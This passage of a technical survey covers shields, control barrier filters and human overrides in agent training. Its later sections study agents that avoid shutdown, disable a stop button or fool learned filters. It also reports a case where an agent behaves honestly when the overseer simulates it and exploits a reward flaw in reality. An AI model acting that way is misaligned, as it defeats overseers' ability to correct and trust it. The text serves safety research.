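A shield can work well even with a crude abstraction of the environment. When Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, the shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the shielded car never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield tracked depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers. The shield prevented every violation of its two rules and left the agent's performance unchanged.

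### Allowing some risk

A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-billion slide as if it were certain. If the probabilities are known, a probabilistic shield can calculate the risk of each action instead:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s').$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the probability of eventual harm from $s'$ if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$, which could come from the cost rule. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the least risky ones.

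Suppose the robot slides on 4% of its moves on the ice. Stepping east from cell 2 then has a 4% risk, because the robot needs one move to get off the ice and can stay beside the parcel afterwards. The shield blocks the step if its threshold is 1% but allows it if the threshold is 5%.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) provide a toolkit that builds such shields for MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds. In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilts. They tried risk thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01. If it would take $d$ slips in a row to reach the lava, the risk is roughly $0.1^d$. By this estimate, a threshold of 0.001 keeps the agent three slips from the lava, and a threshold of 0.01 lets it come within two.

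With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In a second demonstration, with a patrolling adversary, Pranger and Könighofer set the threshold to zero and let the adversary act in the worst possible way, which returns to the original kind of game. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary.

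Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, however. If the robot on the ice makes ten round trips, it crosses twenty times. Each crossing has a 4% chance of ending in the pit, which is below the 5% limit, but the chance of falling in at some point is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a shield can't both enforce a limit on the total risk and allow every policy that respects it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities.) Imagine that a coin toss sends a robot to the left or the right room, that each room has one reckless action which always causes a crash, and that the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A robot that is reckless only in the left room crashes half the time, which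 respects the limit, so the shield must allow the reckless action there. The same goes for the right room. But a robot that is reckless in both rooms always crashes, and the shield can't distinguish it from the other two because it observes only the room where the robot is.

Some compromise is necessary, and Heck and colleagues accept a less permissive shield. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then considers other actions one at a time, from a log of what the agent has tried, and allows each one only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In the two-room example, whichever reckless action the shield considers first uses up all the risk the limit allows.

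In a simulated drone delivery task, this shield was applied to an agent that ignored safety. Without a shield, the agent failed 24% of the time.

| Limit on failures | Failures with the shield | Agent's choices allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 66% |

Raising the limit from zero to 5% gave the agent very little extra freedom here. For comparison, a shield that judged each action separately allowed every action on a power-management task, and the agent failed 48% of the time despite a nominal limit of 1%.

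Another common shortcut is to calculate the risk over only the next few steps. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps while keeping the risk threshold at 5%. In one of their tasks, an agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

| Steps looked ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
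|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 22% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a small danger at every step. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40% of episodes ended badly. When it looked ahead 100 steps, the length of the road, the shield kept the agent on the safe road. So a 5% threshold means little unless we also know over how many steps the shield adds up the risk.

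### Steering and braking

For a robot arm or a car, an action is usually a continuous quantity such as a force or a steering angle, and engineers can ask for the smallest safe change to it. The standard tool is a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the boundary. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$ under action $u$, the filter solves

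$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which $h$ changes. The margin $h$ may shrink, but no faster than a fraction $\alpha$ of its current size per second, so it never drops below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative. If the agent's action satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it.

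If a slow vehicle can set its speed directly and $h$ is its distance from a wall, the condition limits its approach speed to $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the limit is 5 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall and 1 metre per second at 2 metres. A larger $\alpha$ lets the filter act later, but it then has to brake harder.

A real car can't change its speed instantly. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the wall is 10 metres away, the car, like the robot on the ice, hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. The margin therefore has to be the distance that would remain after braking to a stop, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $b$ the maximum deceleration. When this margin reaches zero, the condition permits only full braking. Choosing a good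 $h$ serves the same purpose as finding the winning set on a grid, and it can be just as difficult.

The filter minimises the size of each change, not the number of changes.

### Learning the model

All of these methods need a model of what the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this unavoidable because there is otherwise no way to know which actions to forbid. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit works only in small environments because it lists every state explicitly. Such a list seems impractical for a coding agent, whose commands can run almost any program.

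A shield can learn part of the model as the agent explores. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities aren't. Their shield estimates a range for each probability and updates the ranges every 1,000 episodes. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

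The cautious version can get stuck because it blocks unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, and if the agent never tries an unfamiliar action, the range never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions, safe or not. The agent missed better routes in two of the five environments without this exception, but the exception means the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

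Caution didn't always produce the safer policy either. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the cautious shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found. The alternatives looked worse only because the shield lacked data on them. Near the gravity well, agents behind the learned shield earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for agents whose shield used the true probabilities, although about 4% of episodes were unsafe in both cases.

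Very little data may not be enough to build a shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with too few samples, the uncertainty was too large to construct a shield that met the required level of safety.

A shield's model of its environment can also go out of date. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield whose assumptions about the environment are written as logical statements. While the agent is running, the shield detects when events contradict one of these statements and rewrites it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) proposes a shield for physical changes that no sensor measures directly. It infers the new dynamics from recent behaviour and blocks actions whose predicted outcome is too uncertain. This shield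 reduced violations in unfamiliar conditions, but only in simulation, and it needs earlier data.

### When the agent doesn't know where it is

Poor sensors may only narrow an agent's current state down to several possibilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields that track these possible states and allow an action only if it is safe from all of them.

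If the robot beside the ice can't tell cell 1 from cell 2, the shield has to block "east" in both, even though the move is harmless in cell 1. The robot can resolve this by moving west. If it was in cell 2, it moves to cell 1, and if it was already in cell 1, it bumps into the wall and stays there. Either way, cell 1 is now the only possible position, so "east" is available again. Similarly, in one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent scanned the grid to find out more after the shield had ruled out two directions.

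Averaged over six tasks, an unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded learner in none. But staying safe isn't the same as getting anywhere. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, a policy that chose at random among the allowed actions reached the exit only 8% of the time, compared with about 1% without a shield. (Unshielded agents can be idle too. In another task, one settled in a corner beyond the reach of the patrolling robots and never moved towards the goal.)

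Carr and colleagues' shields keep the agent out of dead ends as well as danger, so the goal is always reachable. An agent that gives every allowed action some probability will then reach it eventually, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

### Goals that must eventually be reached

A shield that acts only when a violation has become certain cannot also enforce a goal such as "keep returning to the charger". The robot could always go later, so the rule is never broken at any particular moment and the shield would never act.

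*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a shield that increases the pressure gradually. It works on policies that assign a probability to each action. The shield counts how many times the robot has passed a turning towards the charger since last taking one, and adds $\gamma$ times that count to the probability of taking the turning, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of enforcement. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

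Suppose the policy takes the turning 1% of the time and $\gamma = 0.01$. After ten missed turnings, the probability of taking it is $0.11/1.10$, or 10%. After 99, it is about 50%. The shield also sets very small probabilities to zero, so eventually the turning is the only option left. Once the robot takes it, the count of missed turnings starts again.

The shield never has to make any particular override here, so "minimal interference" needs a new definition. Anand and colleagues offer two. The first compares the robot's behavior with and without the shield. For any history length and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the shield can be set weak enough that every history of that length that could still lead to success is at most $\varepsilon$ less likely than it would be without the shield.

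The second definition measures the distance between the policy's action probabilities and the shielded ones at each step, multiplies it by a weight that can depend on the history, and averages the result over the whole run. Suitable settings can make this average arbitrarily small, but only if the rule never requires the robot to give up an action altogether. If the policy's most probable action is unsafe, the shield has to keep changing the policy's choice, and the average can't be made arbitrarily small.

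A weaker shield is better under both definitions, but it generally makes the robot wait longer for the charger. The first definition even allows a shield that does almost nothing for the first thousand steps, if those are the histories being compared. Neither definition specifies how long a delay is acceptable, which depends on the battery and the job. Anand and colleagues therefore let an operator change $\gamma$ while the robot is running, for example to send it to the charger urgently when its battery is low.

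## How do overrides change the data the agent learns from?

While an overseer is active, some of the actions that reach the road or the file system come from the agent and the rest come from the overseer. Let $g(s)$, the gate, be the probability that the overseer overrides in state $s$. If the agent's policy is $\pi$ and the overseer's is $\pi_o$, the policy that actually runs is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = g(s)\,\pi_o(a \mid s) + (1-g(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

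*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a human taking over from a self-driving car this way. The gate is 1 in states the human considers unsafe and 0 elsewhere. If the overseer can only block actions, $\pi_o$ is the policy of doing nothing.

Each action affects which state comes next, so an override has effects after it ends. If $d_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, then

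$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

When an overseer can override the agent, the training data come from the states the two reach together rather than the states the agent would reach alone. If a safety driver takes the wheel whenever the car is 20 cm off centre, the data contain almost nothing from 60 cm off centre, even if the agent would often drift that far by itself.

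Overrides can keep an agent out of some situations, so its training data lack them. This doesn't matter if the overseer is permanent, as many shields are. But an agent that will later run alone faces a distribution shift, because it will meet those situations without having trained on them.

### How small errors grow

In the extreme case the gate is always 1, so a human expert does all the driving and the agent learns by copying the recorded actions. This is called behaviour cloning. Suppose the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, and each step of a $T$-step drive costs between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result that the agent's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$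 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100, the maximum cost of the whole drive, so every step could go wrong.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. The agent makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it is completely lost from then on, it gets all $T-t+1$ remaining steps wrong. Summing over $t$ gives an expected total of about 37 wrong steps for these numbers. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected total is 4.9 for a 100-step drive and 18.8 for a 200-step drive, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

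Suppose instead that the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the agent itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

This follows from starting with a drive in which the expert makes all 100 decisions and handing them to the agent one at a time, from first to last. Each handover matters only if the agent disagrees with the expert at that step, and the expert then finishes the drive. Each handover therefore adds at most $u\varepsilon$ on average, and $T$ handovers add at most $uT\varepsilon$. If a mistake loses at most one step, this total is 1 instead of 100. If a single mistake can put the car in a ditch, $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

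Nobody knows which states the agent will reach until it has a policy, so Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds. In each round, the current policy controls the agent, the expert labels every state the agent visits with the right action, and the next policy trains on all the labels so far. The expert may also take each action with probability $\beta$, as long as the average of $\beta$ over the rounds shrinks to zero.

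After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the training loss of the best single policy in hindsight, averaged over the states visited in all rounds. The theorem requires a bounded, strongly convex loss that is never smaller than the error rate, a $\beta$ that shrinks exponentially, and unlimited driving in each round. A version for limited driving needs many more rounds. As the survey *Physical AI* points out, the bound also depends on how low the loss can get in the visited states. If no available policy can copy the expert near the edge of the road, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large.

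Overrides give the agent less data than DAgger assumes. The human usually labels only the states in which the human is driving, and taking over cuts short the agent's worst mistakes. Kelly and colleagues accept this for practical reasons: when drivers' commands take effect only at random moments, the controls seem to lag and the drivers steer worse. In simulated driving among parked cars, the agent learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger when the human kept control until the car was safe.

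### Is copying really so bad?

The $T^2$ bound concerns error rates, and cloning looks better when judged by how much data it needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the log loss, which penalises the policy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that the learner uses the same policy at every step. The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$. Without further assumptions, even interactive methods can't improve on this in the worst case.

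That comparison counts whole drives, but Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states and prove that interactive labels can be more cost-effective. If the total reward is at most $R$ and a mistake lowers it by at most $u$, the comparison favours interactive labels when each one costs much less than $R/u$ times as much as a recorded one. For a 100-step drive with a reward of 1 per step and $u = 2$, the break-even price is 50 times that of a recorded label.

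Steering is also harder to copy than a choice from a list, because the agent never matches the expert's angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with $T$, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Plain cloning avoids this if the demonstrations are spread out enough, which is a strong reason to collect data away from the ideal path for cars and robot arms.

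### Stepping in early or late

Suppose a car starts drifting towards the edge of its lane once every 100 steps. It passes three marks on the way: 20 cm off centre, 60 cm off centre, and the edge itself. At any mark where the agent has seen enough corrections, it steers back 90% of the time. Elsewhere it keeps drifting. A human can always save the car at the first two marks but fails 2% of the time at the edge. The overseer makes 300 overrides during training, and the agent then drives alone. (All of these numbers are invented.)

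| Where the overseer steps in | Crashes in training | Crashes in 100,000 steps alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always at 20 cm | 0 | 100 |
| Always at the edge | 6 | 100 |
| 100 times at each mark | 2 | 1 |

The early overseer's data include no examples of the edge or of how to get back from it, so an agent that misses its one chance to correct ends up in the ditch. The late overseer's data include both, but overriding late led to six crashes. The late data also lack examples of what to do when the car is drifting outwards at the 60 cm and 20 cm marks, because the human drives back past them with the car pointing inwards.

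Mixing the three gives the agent three chances to recover, so it crashes on 1 drift in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. Within about 2,000 steps of driving alone, the agent avoids two crashes, which offsets the two in training. The real gain would be smaller, because whatever made the agent miss its first chance may also make it miss the next. Having the human start some demonstrations near the edge at low speed would be safer still, and would spread out the data without waiting for the agent to get into trouble.

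Two recent experiments measured the effect of override timing, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot with a program as the expert, using the same amount of correction data for each delay. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in promptly, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one. Their explanation is that a robot rescued just before it hits a tree learns to avoid trees, but may not learn to stay on its path.

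Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, found that it helped for the expert to wait before taking over. Their simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. The expert, again a program, took over at a fixed step and finished the task. With the same number of expert actions, the retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when it had taken over at step 80.

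The two results are compatible because "early" means something different in each. When the overseer took over immediately in the drawer task, much of the data covered movements the robot could already make. The delayed overrides of the humanoid began after errors had built up. Both results suggest stepping in just before the agent reaches the part it can't do, which is hard for an overseer who doesn't yet know which part that is.

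### Few corrections among many ordinary steps

A working agent needs few corrections, and they come from unusually hard situations. If a dataset has 10,000 ordinary steps and 200 corrected ones, and training samples every step with equal probability, corrected steps make up only about 2% of the samples the agent is trained on.

Designers often give the human's corrections more weight. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) keeps both the agent's steps and the human's, with an adjustable weight that favours the human's. *AutoIntervene* samples old and new data in a ratio of 2 to 1. With 10,000 old steps and 200 new corrections, each correction would count 25 times as much as an old step.

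The weight given to corrections matters mainly when the agent can't tell apart states that need different actions. Suppose that, in fog, the camera can't distinguish the centre of the lane from the edge. Steering back is the right action in 2% of the foggy cases in the original data but a third of those in the reweighted data, so an agent that copies the reweighted proportions will swerve when it doesn't need to. With a low weight, the agent may hardly learn the correction at all.

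Targeted corrections can still improve an agent far more than ordinary demonstrations. In *AutoIntervene*'s tests on seven real two-armed tasks, average success rose from 31% to 80% after two rounds of automatic overrides. Extra full demonstrations raised it to only 56%, although they took nearly four times as much of the operator's time. When operators decided for themselves when to take over and hand back control, success reached 69%. *AutoIntervene* attributes part of the gap between 69% and 80% to operators who kept control after the robot had recovered, which diluted the corrections with examples of things the robot could already do. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

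### The steps before an override

The seconds before an override usually contain the mistake that caused it. An agent that imitates its whole log will copy that mistake, so *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) treats the steps just before an override as lower-quality data. Deciding how far back to go is hard, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that methods which attribute an override to earlier steps need a carefully tuned setting.

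Zhu and colleagues labelled all 30 steps before an override as bad, which worked poorly because many of those steps were fine. An override may not be caused by any single bad step. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Judged one at a time, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions elsewhere. People stepped in when progress had stalled over a longer stretch, so the decision to override depends on recent history as well as the current state.

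The human's part of the log also has flaws. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recorded interventions include undesirable states because drivers take time to react. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, the corrections were worse than full human demonstrations of the same task, and they often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The training algorithm has to let the agent learn from such corrections without copying their faults.

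### A gate that moves

As the agent improves, it gets into trouble less often, so overrides add fewer labels to its training data. In the last of Kelly and colleagues' five rounds, the car needed so little help that they collected fewer labels than planned. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) builds this decline into an automatic gate, which triggers fewer requests for help as the agent's actions come to match the human's.

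The overseer's standards can change too. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık model a person who steps in when their own action seems much better than what they expect the robot to do, after allowing for the effort of stepping in. In this model, a person who comes to trust the robot will override it less, even if the robot hasn't changed. Zhu and colleagues saw some human overseers react too late and others wait to see whether the car would recover by itself.

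A log that pools several rounds therefore combines data from different policies and different patterns of oversight. If a step has no override, the overseer may have been watching and approved of it in round one, or may have trusted the agent and not been looking in round five. Kelly and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they set a warning threshold for their car. They used the agent's measured uncertainty at only the last quarter of the takeovers, because those came from policies most like the final one.

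Recording how late each override was also helps. Zhu and colleagues asked human experts to grade this on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that the expert could no longer prevent. On a simulated motorway, 34% of drives ended in a crash or off the road after training with these grades, compared with 58% after training with the delays the researchers had planned in advance.

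### What would have happened otherwise

When an overseer takes over, nobody sees whether the agent would have failed. Suppose an agent approaches a sharp bend 1,000 times and would crash 400 of those times if left alone. A careful overseer takes over 950 times without crashing and leaves the agent in control only on the 50 approaches that look safest, five of which end in a crash.

The crash rate is 0.5% if we count every override as a safe outcome, and 95.5% if we count every override as a prevented crash. Leaving out the overrides gives 5 in 50, or 10%. None of these is close to the true 40%, and without further assumptions we can conclude from the log only that the rate is between 0.5% and 95.5%.

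A risk predictor has the same problem. If it is trained on the first version of the log, it learns that the bend is very safe, because the driver was so careful there. If it then replaces the driver, it won't override the agent at the bend, and crashes will follow. A predictor trained on the second version learns to predict what the driver would do, including false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues get some information about the timing of takeovers without any extra risk. For a short time after the expert takes over, they let the robot's policy keep proposing actions, but don't carry them out. The takeover was probably too early if the proposals match the expert's actions, and probably too late if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement. But the proposals are for states that the expert has reached, so they can't show where the robot would have ended up without the takeover.

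In a simulator, engineers can save the state at the moment of the override and let a simulated agent continue from there many times. Even if the simulator is perfect, they need about 150 continuations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2%, the threshold in the earlier cost example. Simulated pedestrians and drivers may also behave differently from real ones. For a coding agent, engineers can use a disposable copy of the project instead, except when a command affects a service outside the copy.

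The most direct remedy is to withhold some overrides. The choice has to be random, because an overseer who picks which ones to withhold will pick those that look safe. Suppose an overseer flags 200 actions, lets a random 20 of them run, and sees 6 failures. The best estimate is that 60 of the 200 would have failed if all had run, but with only 20 trials the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Withholding an override also risks harm. In the earlier example, where 8% of flagged actions were harmful, letting one run causes an average loss of about 3 units.

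Seeing what happens when nobody steps in requires letting failures happen, so the method can't be used for the worst failures, which an overseer most needs to predict. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated motorway, where crashes do no harm, adding drives without any overseer to the training data cut the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road from 50% to 34%. Those drives also gave the agent more data, so the improvement can't all be credited to showing it what happens without an override.

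## Does the agent come to ignore its overseer, rely on it or avoid it?

After an override, the designers have to decide whether the learning procedure credits the outcome to the action the agent proposed or the one the overseer executed. Suppose a robot at the edge of a cliff proposes "right", which would take it over the edge. The overseer executes "left" instead, and the robot backs onto safe ground.

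Say the agent's estimate $Q$ starts at 4 for both actions. Stepping back is worth 10, the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of being on safe ground. Each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

| How the designers treat the override | Estimate for "left" | Estimate for "right" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the update | 4 | 4 |
| Credit the proposed action | 4 | 7 |
| Credit the executed action | 7 | 4 |
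| Credit the executed action and give the blocked one −20 | 7 | −8 |

Suppose the agent proposes "right", the overseer changes it to "left", and the resulting reward is credited to "right". The agent then comes to prefer "right". This does no harm while the overseer keeps making the correction, but the agent now relies on it. Alshiekh and colleagues allow this arrangement only if the shield, their version of the overseer, stays on after training.

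If the executed action gets the credit, the agent learns that "left" is good but learns nothing about "right", so its estimate of 4 for "right" remains a starting guess. If that guess had been 12, the agent would have kept proposing "right" forever, because its estimate for "left" never rises above 10 and it never experiences the fall that would correct the 12.

A penalty teaches the agent to avoid "right" without having to fall first. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on here too, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

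*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares these options on a simulated quadrotor, averaging results over five learning algorithms. Crediting the proposed action but subtracting a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest override rate per step. Crediting the executed action helped when the filter made the smallest safe correction but did harm when the filter substituted a random safe action, possibly because the agent's policy would rarely have chosen that action.

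### Safe interruptibility

When overrides reduce an agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If each job counts as one step, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the outdoor work matters more. Another agent might avoid overrides by learning to disable its stop button.

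Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an override as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, not as an event in the environment. The policy that runs is the earlier mixture of the agent's policy $\pi$ and the overseer's policy $\pi_o$, with the gate $g(s) = \theta_t I(s)$, where $I(s)$ is the probability that the overseer calls for an override in state $s$ and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the call takes effect at time $t$.

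The agent's policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any choice of $I$ and $\pi_o$, there is some schedule of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 under which

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, including overrides. $V^{\pi}$ is the expected future reward if the agent follows $\pi$ with no further overrides, and $V^{*}$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. The formula means that, however often the overseer has stepped in, the agent eventually acts as if nobody will step in again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek overrides. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once.

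Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both correct $Q(s,a)$ for the action that ran, but towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, even if the overseer forces a different one. For the warehouse robot, the best action outside is to carry a box, so going out is worth 1. A shutdown changes only the estimated value of shutting down. Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken next, which was a shutdown half the time, so going out is worth 0.5 and the robot sorts boxes instead. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action in the update, $a_{\text{next}}$, from the agent's own policy rather than using the one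 actually taken.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the overseer can't block an action every time. In one schedule that works, on the $n$-th visit to a state the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and an override takes effect with probability $1-1/\sqrt{n}$. With two actions to choose from, the robot at the cliff then goes right with probability at least

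$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{2n}.$$

That is 1 in 200 on the hundredth visit and 1 in 20,000 on the ten-thousandth. The falls become rare but never stop, and we should expect about five or more in the first 10,000 visits. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which means it can recover from every fall. This is a serious restriction because the most important overrides prevent irreversible damage.

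Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act almost optimally in any deterministic computable environment. This agent is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in the same way.

### What each algorithm optimises

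*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers some of those methods with a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with an added function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, this probability is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because $P_A$ depends on the whole policy, the model can also describe an overseer who considers what the agent would do in other situations.

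Without overrides, the objectives below all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart once $P_A$ differs from $\pi$.

| Objective | Example | Value given to the next state | What the resulting policy is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | A world without overrides |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$ | A world without overrides |
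| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from $P_A$ | A world with overrides on later steps but not on the current one |
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None: the method scores whole policies by total reward | The world as it is, overrides included |

Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary algorithm, and virtual Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modified version. $P_A$ doesn't appear in the equations for Q-learning or virtual Sarsa, so their solutions are the same with or without an overseer. The equation for empirical Sarsa is the usual one for the mixed policy that actually runs, so the agent values future states correctly but picks its current action as though the overseer won't override it.

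Empirical Sarsa may have nothing to converge to. For example, an overseer might replace an action only when the agent is certain to choose it. The action would look best to the agent until it settled on that action, when the overseer's replacements would make it look bad.

An agent can avoid overrides by moving to places with less oversight, or by changing its policy so that it passes the overseer's check. Evolution strategies have an incentive to do both, empirical Sarsa has an incentive only to move, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have no incentive to do either. Langlois and Everitt cite the Atari experiments, where an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter, as an example of the trouble that avoiding overrides can cause.

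### An overseer that runs a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a tiny environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent ends up in reality, the overseer simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

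They trained each of four algorithms 100 times, and for each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
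| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (An honest agent) | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa never adapt to the overseer, who catches them every time they reach reality. Empirical Sarsa stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. More generally, training that rewards an agent for getting past its overseer can produce an agent that only looks compliant.

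Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best of the four algorithms despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. That argument depends on someone noticing the failures and fixing the reward function.

### The off switch and the whisky

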